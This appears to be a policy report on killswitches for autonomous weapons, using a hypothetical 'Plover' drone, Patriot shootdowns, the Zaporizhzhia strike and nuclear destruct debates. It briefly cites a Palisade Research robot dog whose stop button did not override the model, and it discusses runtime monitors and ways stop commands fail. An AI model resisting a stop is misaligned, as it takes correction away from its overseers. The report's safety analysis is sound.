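A fuze starts out safe, and most faults leave it that way. A killswitch can prevent arming just by withholding something the fuze needs to arm, but reversing arming requires a part to work, on time, against stored energy already in place. Many mechanical fuzes use the forces of launch to release locks and let a spring move the detonator into line with the main charge, and they have no motor to move the detonator back.

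Electronic fuzes are easier to reverse because they typically store their firing energy in a capacitor, which a resistor can drain. Under the current definition, quoted in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018), a fuze without a physical barrier is armed when the energy available to the initiator, the part that starts the explosion, reaches the highest level at which the initiator reliably doesn't fire. To disarm the fuze, a stop has to bring the energy back below that level.

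Suppose the Plover's capacitor holds 1,500 volts and its initiator can't fire below 500. With a capacitor of 0.2 microfarads and a resistor of 1 million ohms, the voltage falls to 500 in

t = 0.2 × ln(1,500 / 500) ≈ 0.22 seconds

where 0.2 is the capacitance in farads multiplied by the resistance in ohms. A diving Plover covers 11 metres in that time. The gate also has to cut off the charging circuit, or it will keep refilling the capacitor.

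The standards never required anything so fast. *MIL-STD-1316E* required fuzes to lose their firing energy within 30 minutes after their armed life ended or they failed. Janow noted that the new revision replaced that figure with a time "as short as practical". Both versions of the requirement mainly concern duds, which someone may later have to handle.

A designer can avoid much of the problem by arming the fuze late. If the Plover's fuze arms 2 seconds before impact, a stop that arrives in the first 18 seconds of the dive only has to prevent arming. A stop that arrives in the last 2 seconds still requires the drain.

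Some loitering munitions let an operator call off an attack after the dive has begun, which their makers call a wave-off or abort. AeroVironment advertises one for its Switchblade 300, a small American munition, and Israel Aerospace Industries offers something similar on the larger Harop. The munition breaks off, climbs and can attack again later. Its operator loses much less by stopping than a range officer who blows up a rocket, and may be more willing to stop when in doubt. But a wave-off also depends on the radio, the autopilot and enough height to climb. If the steering software carries it out, it has the weaknesses of any software check.

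### Emergency stops in industry

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop for factory machines. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine comes to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on afterward.

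An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it must leave the machine's motors without power. The related standard ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to take priority over every other function. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, and the latch on the Plover's gate follows the same idea. The red button for Palisade Research's robot dog did not take priority over the model.

The categories work well for a gun on the ground. Category 0 suits a fixed turret whose trigger needs electricity. A ground robot on a slope may need category 1, so that it can brake and point its gun somewhere safe before the power goes off. Neither category fits the Plover during a dive, because cutting its power doesn't bring it to rest. It needs power to climb, so its motor and fins would follow something closer to category 2, while its firing circuit follows category 0. That way, the firing circuit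 loses power even if the climb fails.

ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other protection. Factories don't rely on the stop alone, because a person has to notice the danger and reach the button in time.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance, rather than the gate, must fly the Plover away from its target after a stop. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches from the complex one to the simple one. The monitor checks only whether the simple controller could still recover, not whether the complex controller is making good decisions, and it switches before recovery becomes impossible.

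The Plover's simple controller makes it climb. Pulling out of a 60-degree dive takes about 40 metres of height. If switching controllers takes 0.3 seconds, the Plover loses another 13 metres first, and its height sensor may be wrong by 5 metres. The monitor should therefore order a climb only above 58 metres. The Plover reaches that height about 1.3 seconds before impact, and below it a stop command can only disarm the warhead. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network steers, so retraining the network doesn't change the 58-metre limit.

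ASTM International, a standards body, set out this approach for aircraft in its practice F3269, first published in 2017. The practice lets builders use a complex function that they can't fully certify if a monitor and a recovery function, both developed to a higher standard, keep the aircraft within safe limits.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is the best evidence that this approach works in service. The system continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a map of the terrain. When a recovery is about to become impossible, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014, and it has saved more than ten pilots. Its designers put the goals "do no harm" and "do not impede" the pilot ahead of avoiding collisions, because pilots would switch off a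 system that interrupted them needlessly. A pilot can also override it, so by this report's definition it is non-overridable only when the pilot is unconscious.

The X-62A, a modified F-16, used similar protections with learned pilots. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force flew it with neural networks in control and eventually had it dogfight a crewed F-16. The safety system could disconnect the experimental controller and return to ordinary flight controls if the aircraft exceeded set limits. Two safety pilots on board could do the same, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The flights showed that engineers can put a learned model in charge of a fast aircraft without trusting it, but not how the design would perform on an uncrewed aircraft as cheap as a small drone.

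A monitor can enforce only limits that it can measure. Height and speed are easy to measure, but an area boundary is harder because the Plover may lose satellite navigation and have to find its position by matching camera images. If the monitor relies on that position too, one bad image match can send the Plover over the boundary while the monitor still registers it as inside. No simple monitor can tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle. That would take another vision network, which would be hard to verify for the same reasons and would probably make some of the same errors. Runtime assurance can keep the Plover within measurable limits and carry out a stop, but a person still has to notice that the target is wrong.

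### What this costs on a cheap drone

Ukrainian units pay roughly $500 for a basic racing-style attack drone. Equipment built to RCC 319 would be too expensive for a drone at that price. However, the Range Commanders Council allows ranges to tailor its rules, and may accept a system without duplicate parts on small vehicles with little room.

A stripped-down version for such a drone might have a second receiver, a small battery and a gate with its switches. Suppose these add 60 grams and $60. The weight would hardly matter on the 8 kg Plover, but a small quadcopter that lifts 1.5 kg would lose 4% of its payload. The money matters more, because fitting 100,000 drones at $60 each costs $6 million, enough to buy 12,000 more drones. An army that is short of drones may reasonably hesitate to fit the parts, particularly if its crews expect to press stop in only a few attacks.

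The cost of testing is harder to estimate. A bench test can put the gate through 2,995 trials in under nine hours, at one every ten seconds. If every trial were a real dive that destroyed a $500 drone, the series would cost about $1.5 million, or $15 per drone over a production run of 100,000. But small manufacturers change their designs often, and if they build only 2,000 drones of one version, the same series would cost about $750 per drone, more than the drone itself.

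Manufacturers can keep that cost down by making the gate a standard module and leaving it alone when they change the camera, the network or the airframe. They would then repeat the expensive trials only for changes that affect the module or the climb, such as a heavier warhead or weaker fins. Bench tests and a few dozen dives would probably be enough for other changes. Manufacturers can save this money only if the stop command doesn't pass through the network.

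## Whether the stop reaches the weapon in time

The gate and its switches act only if someone decides to send a stop command and the radio delivers it. People and radio links both fail far more often than a good fuze circuit, and adding another switch to the weapon doesn't make either more reliable.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented cases of people failing to stop an automated weapon involve the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Its computers track and classify objects on radar and, according to MIT Technology Review, display the results as icons on a screen. The Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, so the Patriot already had a killswitch in 2003, when its missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three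 aircrew during the invasion of Iraq.

The first was a British Tornado jet, descending towards its base in Kuwait at about 2.48 in the morning on 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without a warning in the cockpit. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

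Nearly everything the crew could see supported firing. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

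The second shootdown happened despite a new safeguard. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, gives the fullest account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Commanders had ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the computers could stay in automatic mode but nothing could fire before someone took a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

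The standby setting was in effect a killswitch, and the director released it without realising that it was the only thing preventing a launch. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, and he doubted that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18. An operator who believes the missile is heading for the right target has no reason to press an abort button.

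The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) pointed to a mismatch between the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the sky over Iraq. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and, by mistake, two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the Patriot's eleven engagements. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a rare error can account for a large share of the alarms. An operator who has watched the system ignore thousands of friendly aircraft therefore has good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust its alarms.

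The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing had already recommended running the system manually.

### The Lohatla gun accident

Some failures happen too fast for any operator to stop. On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the Lohatla training ground. Defence minister Lekota told parliament that eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrels in place (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). Technicians had just fixed a stoppage in the gun at the right-hand end. When firing resumed, that gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds along the row in under a second.

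Accounts of how long the burst lasted differ. The minister said an eighth of a second, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), while Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. A barrel of this type fires about nine rounds a second, so an eighth of a second can't be right, but the burst was probably over within about two seconds. Someone standing beside the gun would need much of that time to realise it was turning the wrong way. An early newspaper story described an officer trying to stop the gun as it emptied its magazines, which doesn't fit the minister's account.

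A board of inquiry blamed the Lohatla accident on a mechanical failure, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, and ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. People often cite Lohatla as a case of a robot weapon running amok, and the South African military first investigated a possible software glitch, but Engelbrecht reports that the police also ruled out software. The defence force had completed the inquiry report but not released it when Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* appeared, so outsiders were relying largely on the minister's summary.

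Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops appeared to have been missing. End-stops physically keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, and Young said they would also have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. If he was right, the end-stops could have prevented deaths that no officer could have prevented with a stop button, so a weapon that can do its damage in two seconds needs limits set beforehand.

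### Over-reliance and the burden of many drones

The Patriot crews had more time than the soldiers at Lohatla, but they relied too heavily on the computer. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley explains that operators have little to do while the automation works, so they begin to skip checks and lose practice at running the system themselves. When something goes wrong, they are slower to notice and must work out what is happening before they can intervene sensibly.

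Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert through long periods when nothing happens. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with someone at the controls. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but similar incidents still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script. Hawley doesn't oppose automation, and he points out that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once.

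Stopping a weapon in time is harder when the operator supervises several. DARPA ran field trials with large groups of ground and air robots. *GURU* (2026) cites a study of those trials by Adams and colleagues, who found that one person could supervise 100 robots, but that the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one team in the programme ended up dividing the work among five roles, including a commander, a swarm operator and an engineer who monitored the robots' condition.

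In a separate DARPA competition, robots explored tunnels with a single human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) recounts how one team designed its robots to need very little human attention. At the first event, the supervisor noticed robots sometimes reporting the wrong objects in the wrong places, so the team added ways for the supervisor to take control. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, although small display improvements reduced it a good deal. Better displays would probably help weapon operators too, but a diving drone can't wait for an answer the way a tunnel robot can.

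Suppose ten Plovers start their 20-second dives together, and the operator needs five seconds to check each target. A stop can make a Plover climb only until about 1.3 seconds before impact, so the operator can finish three checks in time. The other seven Plovers attack unchecked. A button that stops all ten would suit a ceasefire, but using it for one suspected ambulance would also call off nine attacks that may be valid, so the operator might hesitate to press it.

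### How far the drone flies in the meantime

Even an alert operator watching a single Plover takes time to act. The delays below are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a good video link and a practised operator.

| Cause of delay | Time | Distance covered at 50 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Video travels to the operator's screen | 0.2 s | 10 m |
| Operator notices that something is wrong | 2.5 s | 125 m |
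| Operator decides and presses stop | 2.0 s | 100 m |
| Radio message arrives and the Plover decodes it | 0.3 s | 15 m |
| Total | 5.0 s | 250 m |

After the command arrives, the Plover still flies about 67 metres before it pulls out of the dive. The mistake therefore has to be visible on screen when the Plover is at least 317 metres from the target, a little over six seconds before impact. If the operator only disarms the warhead, the Plover flies 11 metres while the capacitor drains, and the limit is about 261 metres.

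An operator has plenty of time to stop a drone that locks onto the wrong vehicle at the start of its dive, but no time if it swerves at the last moment, as the Lancet that hit a pile of debris did. Cutting the radio delay to zero would gain only 15 metres, while one more second of hesitation by the operator loses 50. Starting the dive from farther away or flying more slowly would help more, but would also give the enemy more time to shoot the drone down.

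### Jamming and onboard autonomy

A jammer transmits on the frequency that the drone's receiver uses, so the operator's signal no longer stands out. A radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the Plover is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from an equally powerful jammer beside the target. The jammer is ten times closer, so its signal arrives 100 times stronger. At 100 metres from the target, it is about 10,000 times stronger. As the Plover dives, a hill may also block the operator's signal altogether.

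The link is therefore likely to be worst near the end of the dive, when the camera has its best view of the target and the operator would have the most reason to press stop. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency help. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect, though the cable adds weight and can snag or break.

The other solution is to build a drone that doesn't need the link. C. J. Chivers of the New York Times Magazine described one such drone in an article excerpted in the Connecticut Debate Association's *This House opposes delegating lethal military decisions to artificial intelligence* (2026). Russian jammers had defeated two ordinary drone attacks on a building near the border. For the third, a Ukrainian crew used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with onboard AI. The pilot and navigator agreed on the building and flipped a switch, and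 the Bumblebee flew itself down. It lost its signal on the way but still hit the building. According to the manufacturer, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025.

People chose the target in that attack, and jamming only kept them from calling it off. But jamming gives armies a reason to automate the choice of target as well. A Plover in search mode can pick a vehicle that no person has seen, even when nobody can tell it to stop.

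### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, published in August and based on the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Investigators examined wreckage of the drone and of other Molniyas, a cheap fixed-wing type that Russia had launched at the city. The drones carried video cameras but reportedly had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

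The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module from the strike held unencrypted data, so the experts could view the terrain pictures it used for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. They believe that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that before reaching its target, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

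Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were Jetson Orins, but the reporters photographed them in two other drones, not the one that killed the three civilians. Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of that drone. The claims about it come from Ukrainian officials and experts. Ukraine is a party to the war, and Russia hasn't publicly confirmed autonomous targeting.

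Radio silence is weak evidence that a drone can't be stopped, because a receiver can listen without transmitting. Missing antennas are stronger evidence. An explosion might destroy an antenna, but some Molniyas failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, and before the July attack Ukraine had found similar wreckage with a camera and no antenna. It seems likely that the drone had no way to receive a command, though an independent examination of its wreckage would make the case much stronger. The choice of propane tanks is also an inference, based on the code and the flight path.

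If so, the stop channel ended at launch, and the people who sent the drone could not have called it off even if they had seen the civilians. Ukraine is moving in the same direction. Tom's Hardware reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the newspaper that Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea and that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

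A small receiver would have made a remote stop at least possible. It wouldn't have to transmit anything, so it wouldn't reveal the drone's position. Builders may still leave it out because it adds cost and gives an enemy a possible way into the drone's systems.

The people of Zaporizhzhia have had to rely on physical obstacles instead. The city's defences now include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and plastic sheets set at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

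### The odds that a stop arrives

For a weapon that does have a receiver, the chance that a stop succeeds is roughly

chance of success = link × receiver × gate

where each term is the probability that the part works when the operator presses stop. Suppose the receiver and the gate each work 999 times in 1,000, and the link works 70% of the time. Then the stop succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.699, or about 70%.

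| Case | Link | Receiver and gate, each | Stop succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 99.9% | 69.9% |
| Perfect hardware | 70% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Hardware that fails ten times as often | 70% | 99% | 68.6% |
| Better link | 90% | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Link near a jammer | 30% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

Perfect hardware would add a tenth of a percentage point, while raising the link's reliability from 70% to 90% would add about 20 points. The last row matters most, because a link that works 70% of the time over a whole flight may work far less often in the final seconds. The formula also assumes that the operator presses stop in time. If operators do so in nine cases out of ten, the starting figure drops to 63%.

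Sending the stop command repeatedly helps when the link fades briefly, as when the drone banks and its own body blocks the antenna. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Repetition doesn't help when a jammer blocks the link for the entire dive, because all three attempts then fail for the same reason.

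### What a weapon does when the link drops

Some stop commands won't arrive, so designers have to decide in advance what the weapon should do when it receives no signal. They can choose from several rules, each with a weakness that the Plover shows fairly clearly.

| Rule | What the Plover does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Finishes its dive or keeps searching | Nobody can call it off |
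| Return | Climbs away and flies back | Needs height, battery power and navigation, and may lead the enemy to its crew |
| Disarm | Makes its warhead safe | Anyone with a jammer can defeat it, and the enemy may recover it |
| Self-destruct | Explodes in the air | Fragments fall on whoever is below, and a short dropout wastes the drone |
| Expire after a set time | Operates until a clock runs out, then disarms or destroys itself | Can attack the wrong target before then |
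| Expire outside a set area | Disarms or destroys itself on leaving a box on the map | Needs to know its position, and can attack the wrong target inside the box |

The first four rules take effect when the drone detects link loss, so designers have to choose how long the link must be silent before the drone treats it as lost. If the Plover waits two seconds, it won't react to most brief fades, but in a dive it will fly another 100 metres. To return, a drone must be able to land with an explosive on board or drop it somewhere harmless first, and many one-way drones can't do either.

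Time and area limits can work without a working link, and jamming can't stop a clock. They mainly limit how far a mistake can spread. At an assumed cruising speed of 30 metres per second, a Plover allowed to attack for its full 40 minutes could travel 72 km, while a five-minute limit would cut that to 9 km. But neither limit replaces a stop command. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone exploded near the petrol station its operators had chosen, so an area limit drawn around the station would probably have saved nobody.

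Designers can combine rules. A Plover might finish a dive at a vehicle its operator marked, but not begin a new attack without a link, and disarm after five minutes in any case. US policy has a similar rule against semi-autonomous weapons attacking new targets after they lose communications.

### Stop commands and renewed permission

A weapon that relies on a stop command carries on if the command doesn't reach it. The alternative is to give the weapon a short-lived permission that the operator has to keep renewing, so that it stops if no renewal arrives. Trains have a similar safeguard, a pedal or handle that applies the brakes if the driver releases it.

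While the radio works, an operator who sees an ambulance can end the attack under either arrangement. If the receiver fails or the signal is jammed, a weapon with a stop command keeps attacking, but a weapon that needs permission to continue breaks off.

Suppose a Plover drone locks on to the wrong target in 50 of 1,000 dives. Operators spot every mistake if they have a link, but jamming blocks the link for the entire dive in 30% of dives. For simplicity, this example assumes that the onboard hardware never fails.

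| | Stop command | Renewed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks that go ahead | 15 | 0 |
| Right attacks that go ahead | 950 | 665 |

Requiring renewed permission prevents 15 attacks on wrong targets but also prevents 285 on right ones, or 19 right attacks for each wrong one. More jamming increases both numbers but leaves the ratio at 19, provided that jamming is equally common in right and wrong attacks. The ratio depends on how often the drone attacks the wrong target. If a quarter of its dives are at the wrong target, as might happen in a crowded town, the requirement prevents three right attacks for each wrong one. If only one dive in 1,000 is at the wrong target, as might be possible against warships far from any civilian vessel, it prevents 999 right attacks for each wrong one. An army could reasonably require renewed permission in the town but not at sea.

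If each permission lasts 30 seconds, the operator can renew it at the start of a dive and the drone will hit before it expires, so jamming is no more likely to stop the attack than if no renewal were needed. If it lasts half a second, ordinary radio fades will end many good attacks. Two seconds would be a sensible starting point for the Plover, although jamming that began in the last two seconds before impact would be too late to stop the attack.

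Renewed permission protects against a lost link, but it also matters who renews it. If software in the ground station does it automatically, the signal shows only that the radio works. If an operator has to hold a button, they may rely too much on the drone and keep holding it out of boredom or habit while the drone dives at the wrong vehicle.

The Patriot is a rough example of the drawback of a strict permission rule. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get approval. The Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

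### The military case for carrying on

Clayton Swope argued in Breaking Defense in 2024 that jammers will sometimes win, whatever engineers do to protect the link, so armies need machines that can decide for themselves what to attack. He observes that soldiers who lose contact with their commanders can still fight and win, while remotely operated machines stop working. A rule that disarms drones on link loss would also let an enemy disarm them just by jamming the link, and an army that followed the rule would be at a serious disadvantage against one that didn't. The gap CSIS found between strikes with and without autonomous navigation suggests how large that disadvantage might be.

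Swope accepts that autonomous weapons will make mistakes, but points out that people do too, sometimes out of anger or revenge. This is true, but soldiers who lose contact can still recognise a surrender, or an ambulance that has pulled up beside their target, and decide not to fire. A small vision network can do this only if its developers anticipated the situation and trained the network for it. The Plover had no judgement of its own to fall back on if it lost contact with its operator.

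The military case for letting a drone continue without a link is also much stronger when it is finishing an attack than when it is starting one. If the Plover loses its link while diving at a vehicle its operator marked, nobody can correct a mistake for up to 20 seconds, but if it loses the link at the start of a search, that can last up to 40 minutes, and no person has seen the target. Most of the benefit in the Bumblebee attack came from finishing the dive. An army could keep that benefit while requiring a working link before a drone chooses a new target.

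Swope would probably reply that this gives up search attacks exactly where jamming is heaviest. That is true, and the loss could be severe for an army facing heavy jamming along the whole front. Time and area limits give up less, but the drone can still make a mistake within them.

Swope also expects Russia and China to be more willing to jam as much of the radio spectrum as they can once their own weapons no longer need it. The same would presumably be true of any army. As more weapons work without a radio link, their owners lose less by jamming, and stop commands become less likely to reach the weapons that still rely on them.

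## Enemies, suppliers and captors who could use or remove the switch

A stop command that gets past the jammers must also come from someone authorized to send it. The gate on the Plover's firing circuit acts on any valid stop, whatever the vision network outputs, so an enemy who has stolen the code can trigger it. Someone with the Plover on a workbench can also remove the gate.

### How a weapon recognises a genuine command

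The simplest proof that a command is genuine is a secret code. The crew loads a random number into the Plover before launch, keeps a copy, and transmits it to stop the attack. Each code should work only once and on only one drone, because an enemy can record it as soon as the crew sends it.

The crew can use a secret key without ever transmitting it. The ground station feeds the key, the message and a running count into a fixed calculation, then sends the message, the count and the result. The Plover repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and accepts the command only if the results match. If an enemy replays a recorded command, the Plover rejects it because the count is out of date.

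Both methods store the secret inside the weapon, which is risky because enemies regularly recover drones. The computer module from the Zaporizhzhia strike held unencrypted data, and a key stored that way would have been just as easy to read. If 200 Plovers share one key, an enemy who recovers a dud can stop the other 199. Giving each Plover its own key prevents this, but a commander then has to send 200 different messages to stop them all.

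Designers can also keep the secret code out of the weapon. The Plover could store only a scrambled version of the code, made by a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse. It would scramble each incoming code the same way and check whether the results match. The code has to be long, because a captor's computer could quickly scramble all four billion possible 32-bit codes and find the one that matches.

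A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. Headquarters signs the stop command with a private key, and every Plover checks the signature with a public key that can't be used for signing. One signed message can stop all 200 drones, and a captured drone contains nothing that helps an enemy forge a stop command.

But these messages are longer, so a poor link is more likely to damage them. The table assumes that interference garbles one bit in 1,000 and that the receiver can't repair errors.

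| What the weapon stores | What a captor could do with it | Length of code or signature | Arrives undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code itself | Stop every drone that shares it | 32 bits | 97% |
| A scrambled code | Nothing useful | 128 bits | 88% |
| A public key | Nothing useful | 512 bits | 60% |

Engineers can close most of this gap by adding spare bits that let the receiver repair errors.

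A captured ground station is worse than a captured drone, because it may hold the keys for ordering attacks as well as stopping them. The original owners can cancel those keys, but a Plover that has lost its link won't receive the cancellation. It makes sense to keep the two sets of keys apart and protect the attack keys more strictly, because a forged attack order can kill people, while a forged stop usually just wastes a drone.

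### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known coded control on a weapon is the permissive action link, or PAL, which American engineers developed in the 1960s to keep a nuclear warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. According to War on the Rocks, PALs protect weapons in storage and transit and keep anyone who gets hold of one from detonating it. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) says that PALs were originally meant to guard against allies, and that they also guard against enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops. It quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing a PAL should be extremely difficult.

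A PAL works only before launch. Blair (2020) explains in *Loose Cannons* that an American launch order carries codes that prove it is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Once a crew has used them and launched the missile, the PAL can't recall it. The Arms Control Association notes that the Air Force requires its nuclear software to have safeguards that make a launch far easier to inhibit than to enable, but these don't recall a missile either.

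A similar lock would make a stolen crate of Plovers only slightly harder to use. A nuclear warhead needs a precisely timed detonation to produce its full yield, which helps designers make the lock hard to bypass. The Plover's 2 kg charge is an ordinary explosive, so a captor could replace the locked fuze with an unlocked one.

### The debate over destroying missiles in flight

American test missiles carry destruct systems that a range officer can trigger by radio, but deployed nuclear missiles don't, and there is no public evidence that they ever have.

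Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that nuclear missiles should have a system for destroying them after launch. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), he cited a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that committed the owner of a weapon launched by accident to "make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it. Almost two decades later, Frankel could find no American system that could do this and no official study of one. Thousands of weapons on American naval vessels also lacked permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that block unauthorised use, so only human procedures could prevent an unauthorised launch.

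He proposed a "destructive action link". Satellites or radars would detect the launch, and the people with authority to order launches would decide whether it was a mistake. If it was, they would send a destruct code to the missile through satellites. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in high orbit would be powerful enough.

Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest way to stop it, but the country under its path might not believe it was harmless and might retaliate. Frankel therefore wanted the warhead destroyed in a way the other side could observe, possibly by a very small nuclear explosion far above the Earth. A cruise missile could disarm itself, turn towards an empty ocean and climb high enough for radar to detect it.

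The military objected that an enemy might use the system first. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, which operated America's bombers and land-based missiles. He warned that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would give enemy agents a chance to "dud" the weapon. The paper also quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who says the command refused to put destruct systems on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to blow them all up in flight. The worry was serious because an enemy who believed it had the codes for such a system might think it could strike first without being hit back.

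Frankel thought cryptography could prevent most of this risk. Each destruct code would be a random number, so an enemy who intercepted one would learn nothing about the next. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the missile accepted only 100 tries, an enemy would have about a one in 43 million chance of guessing it. The owner would change the codes periodically and could split each one between several centres, so a spy at one centre couldn't steal a whole code.

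Frankel conceded that none of this could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. Frankel proposed a separate "disable code", which commanders could send once they had irrevocably decided on war. It would permanently switch off the destruct system, so an enemy could no longer use stolen destruct codes.

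A code that disables the switch is a good answer to the fear of losing the whole force in an authorised war, because Frankel mainly wanted to stop unauthorised launches. But the disable code must also be kept secret, since anyone who obtained it could make a rogue missile unstoppable. Frankel therefore suggested keeping those codes with senior commanders, even if they had delegated the power to launch.

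Retired submarine commanders told him that the equipment would make their weapons more complex and less reliable. They still disliked it less than PALs, because a commander could still fire, even if the equipment then undid the launch.

Frankel also considered how the system might change decisions to launch. Leaders who planned to fire before incoming missiles landed would have about 20 more minutes to discover a false alarm. But they might launch more readily if they thought they could undo the launch. Frankel doubted that a president would gamble like this, because none had in 40 years.

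### The same arguments applied to cheap drones

Frankel's case for correcting a mistake after launch applies well to drones, which armies launch far more often than nuclear missiles. Such corrections are also easier to make with drones. The Plover's operator already has a camera feed and a radio, whereas Frankel's proposal required satellites and redesigned warheads, and nobody has to convince a nuclear power that a Plover is harmless.

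An enemy who obtained the stop codes would be less of a threat to drones than to nuclear missiles. A country might not discover that its missile codes had leaked until it was fighting the war it had built the missiles for. Drone crews would probably notice within days that their attacks kept breaking off, and could load new codes. If an enemy stopped 200 basic drones costing $500 each, the army would lose $100,000 and some attacks that may have mattered a good deal to the soldiers nearby, but it would not lose its ability to deter a nuclear war.

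Frankel's missiles stored the code itself, and he assumed that the codes would sit in guarded missile fields. Drones are much easier to capture, and an enemy could extract a code stored in the same way, so a signature or a scrambled code suits drones better.

The code that disables the stop button is also poorly suited to drones. A nuclear power might send it once, at the start of a catastrophe, but a drone unit under pressure could send it before every flight, and the button would then do nothing.

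Operators seem more likely to be tempted to launch first and reconsider later with drones than with missiles. An operator who isn't sure a vehicle is a valid target may start the drone's dive anyway and count on calling it off, even though jamming is likely to be worst just before impact.

### Suppliers and the F-35

Buyers of foreign weapons worry that the manufacturer or its government has its own switch. This fear spread in March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. Politicians and commentators in Europe and Canada asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35, an American fighter that many allies fly or have ordered. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that the F-35's kill switch was more than a rumour, but he gave no public technical evidence.

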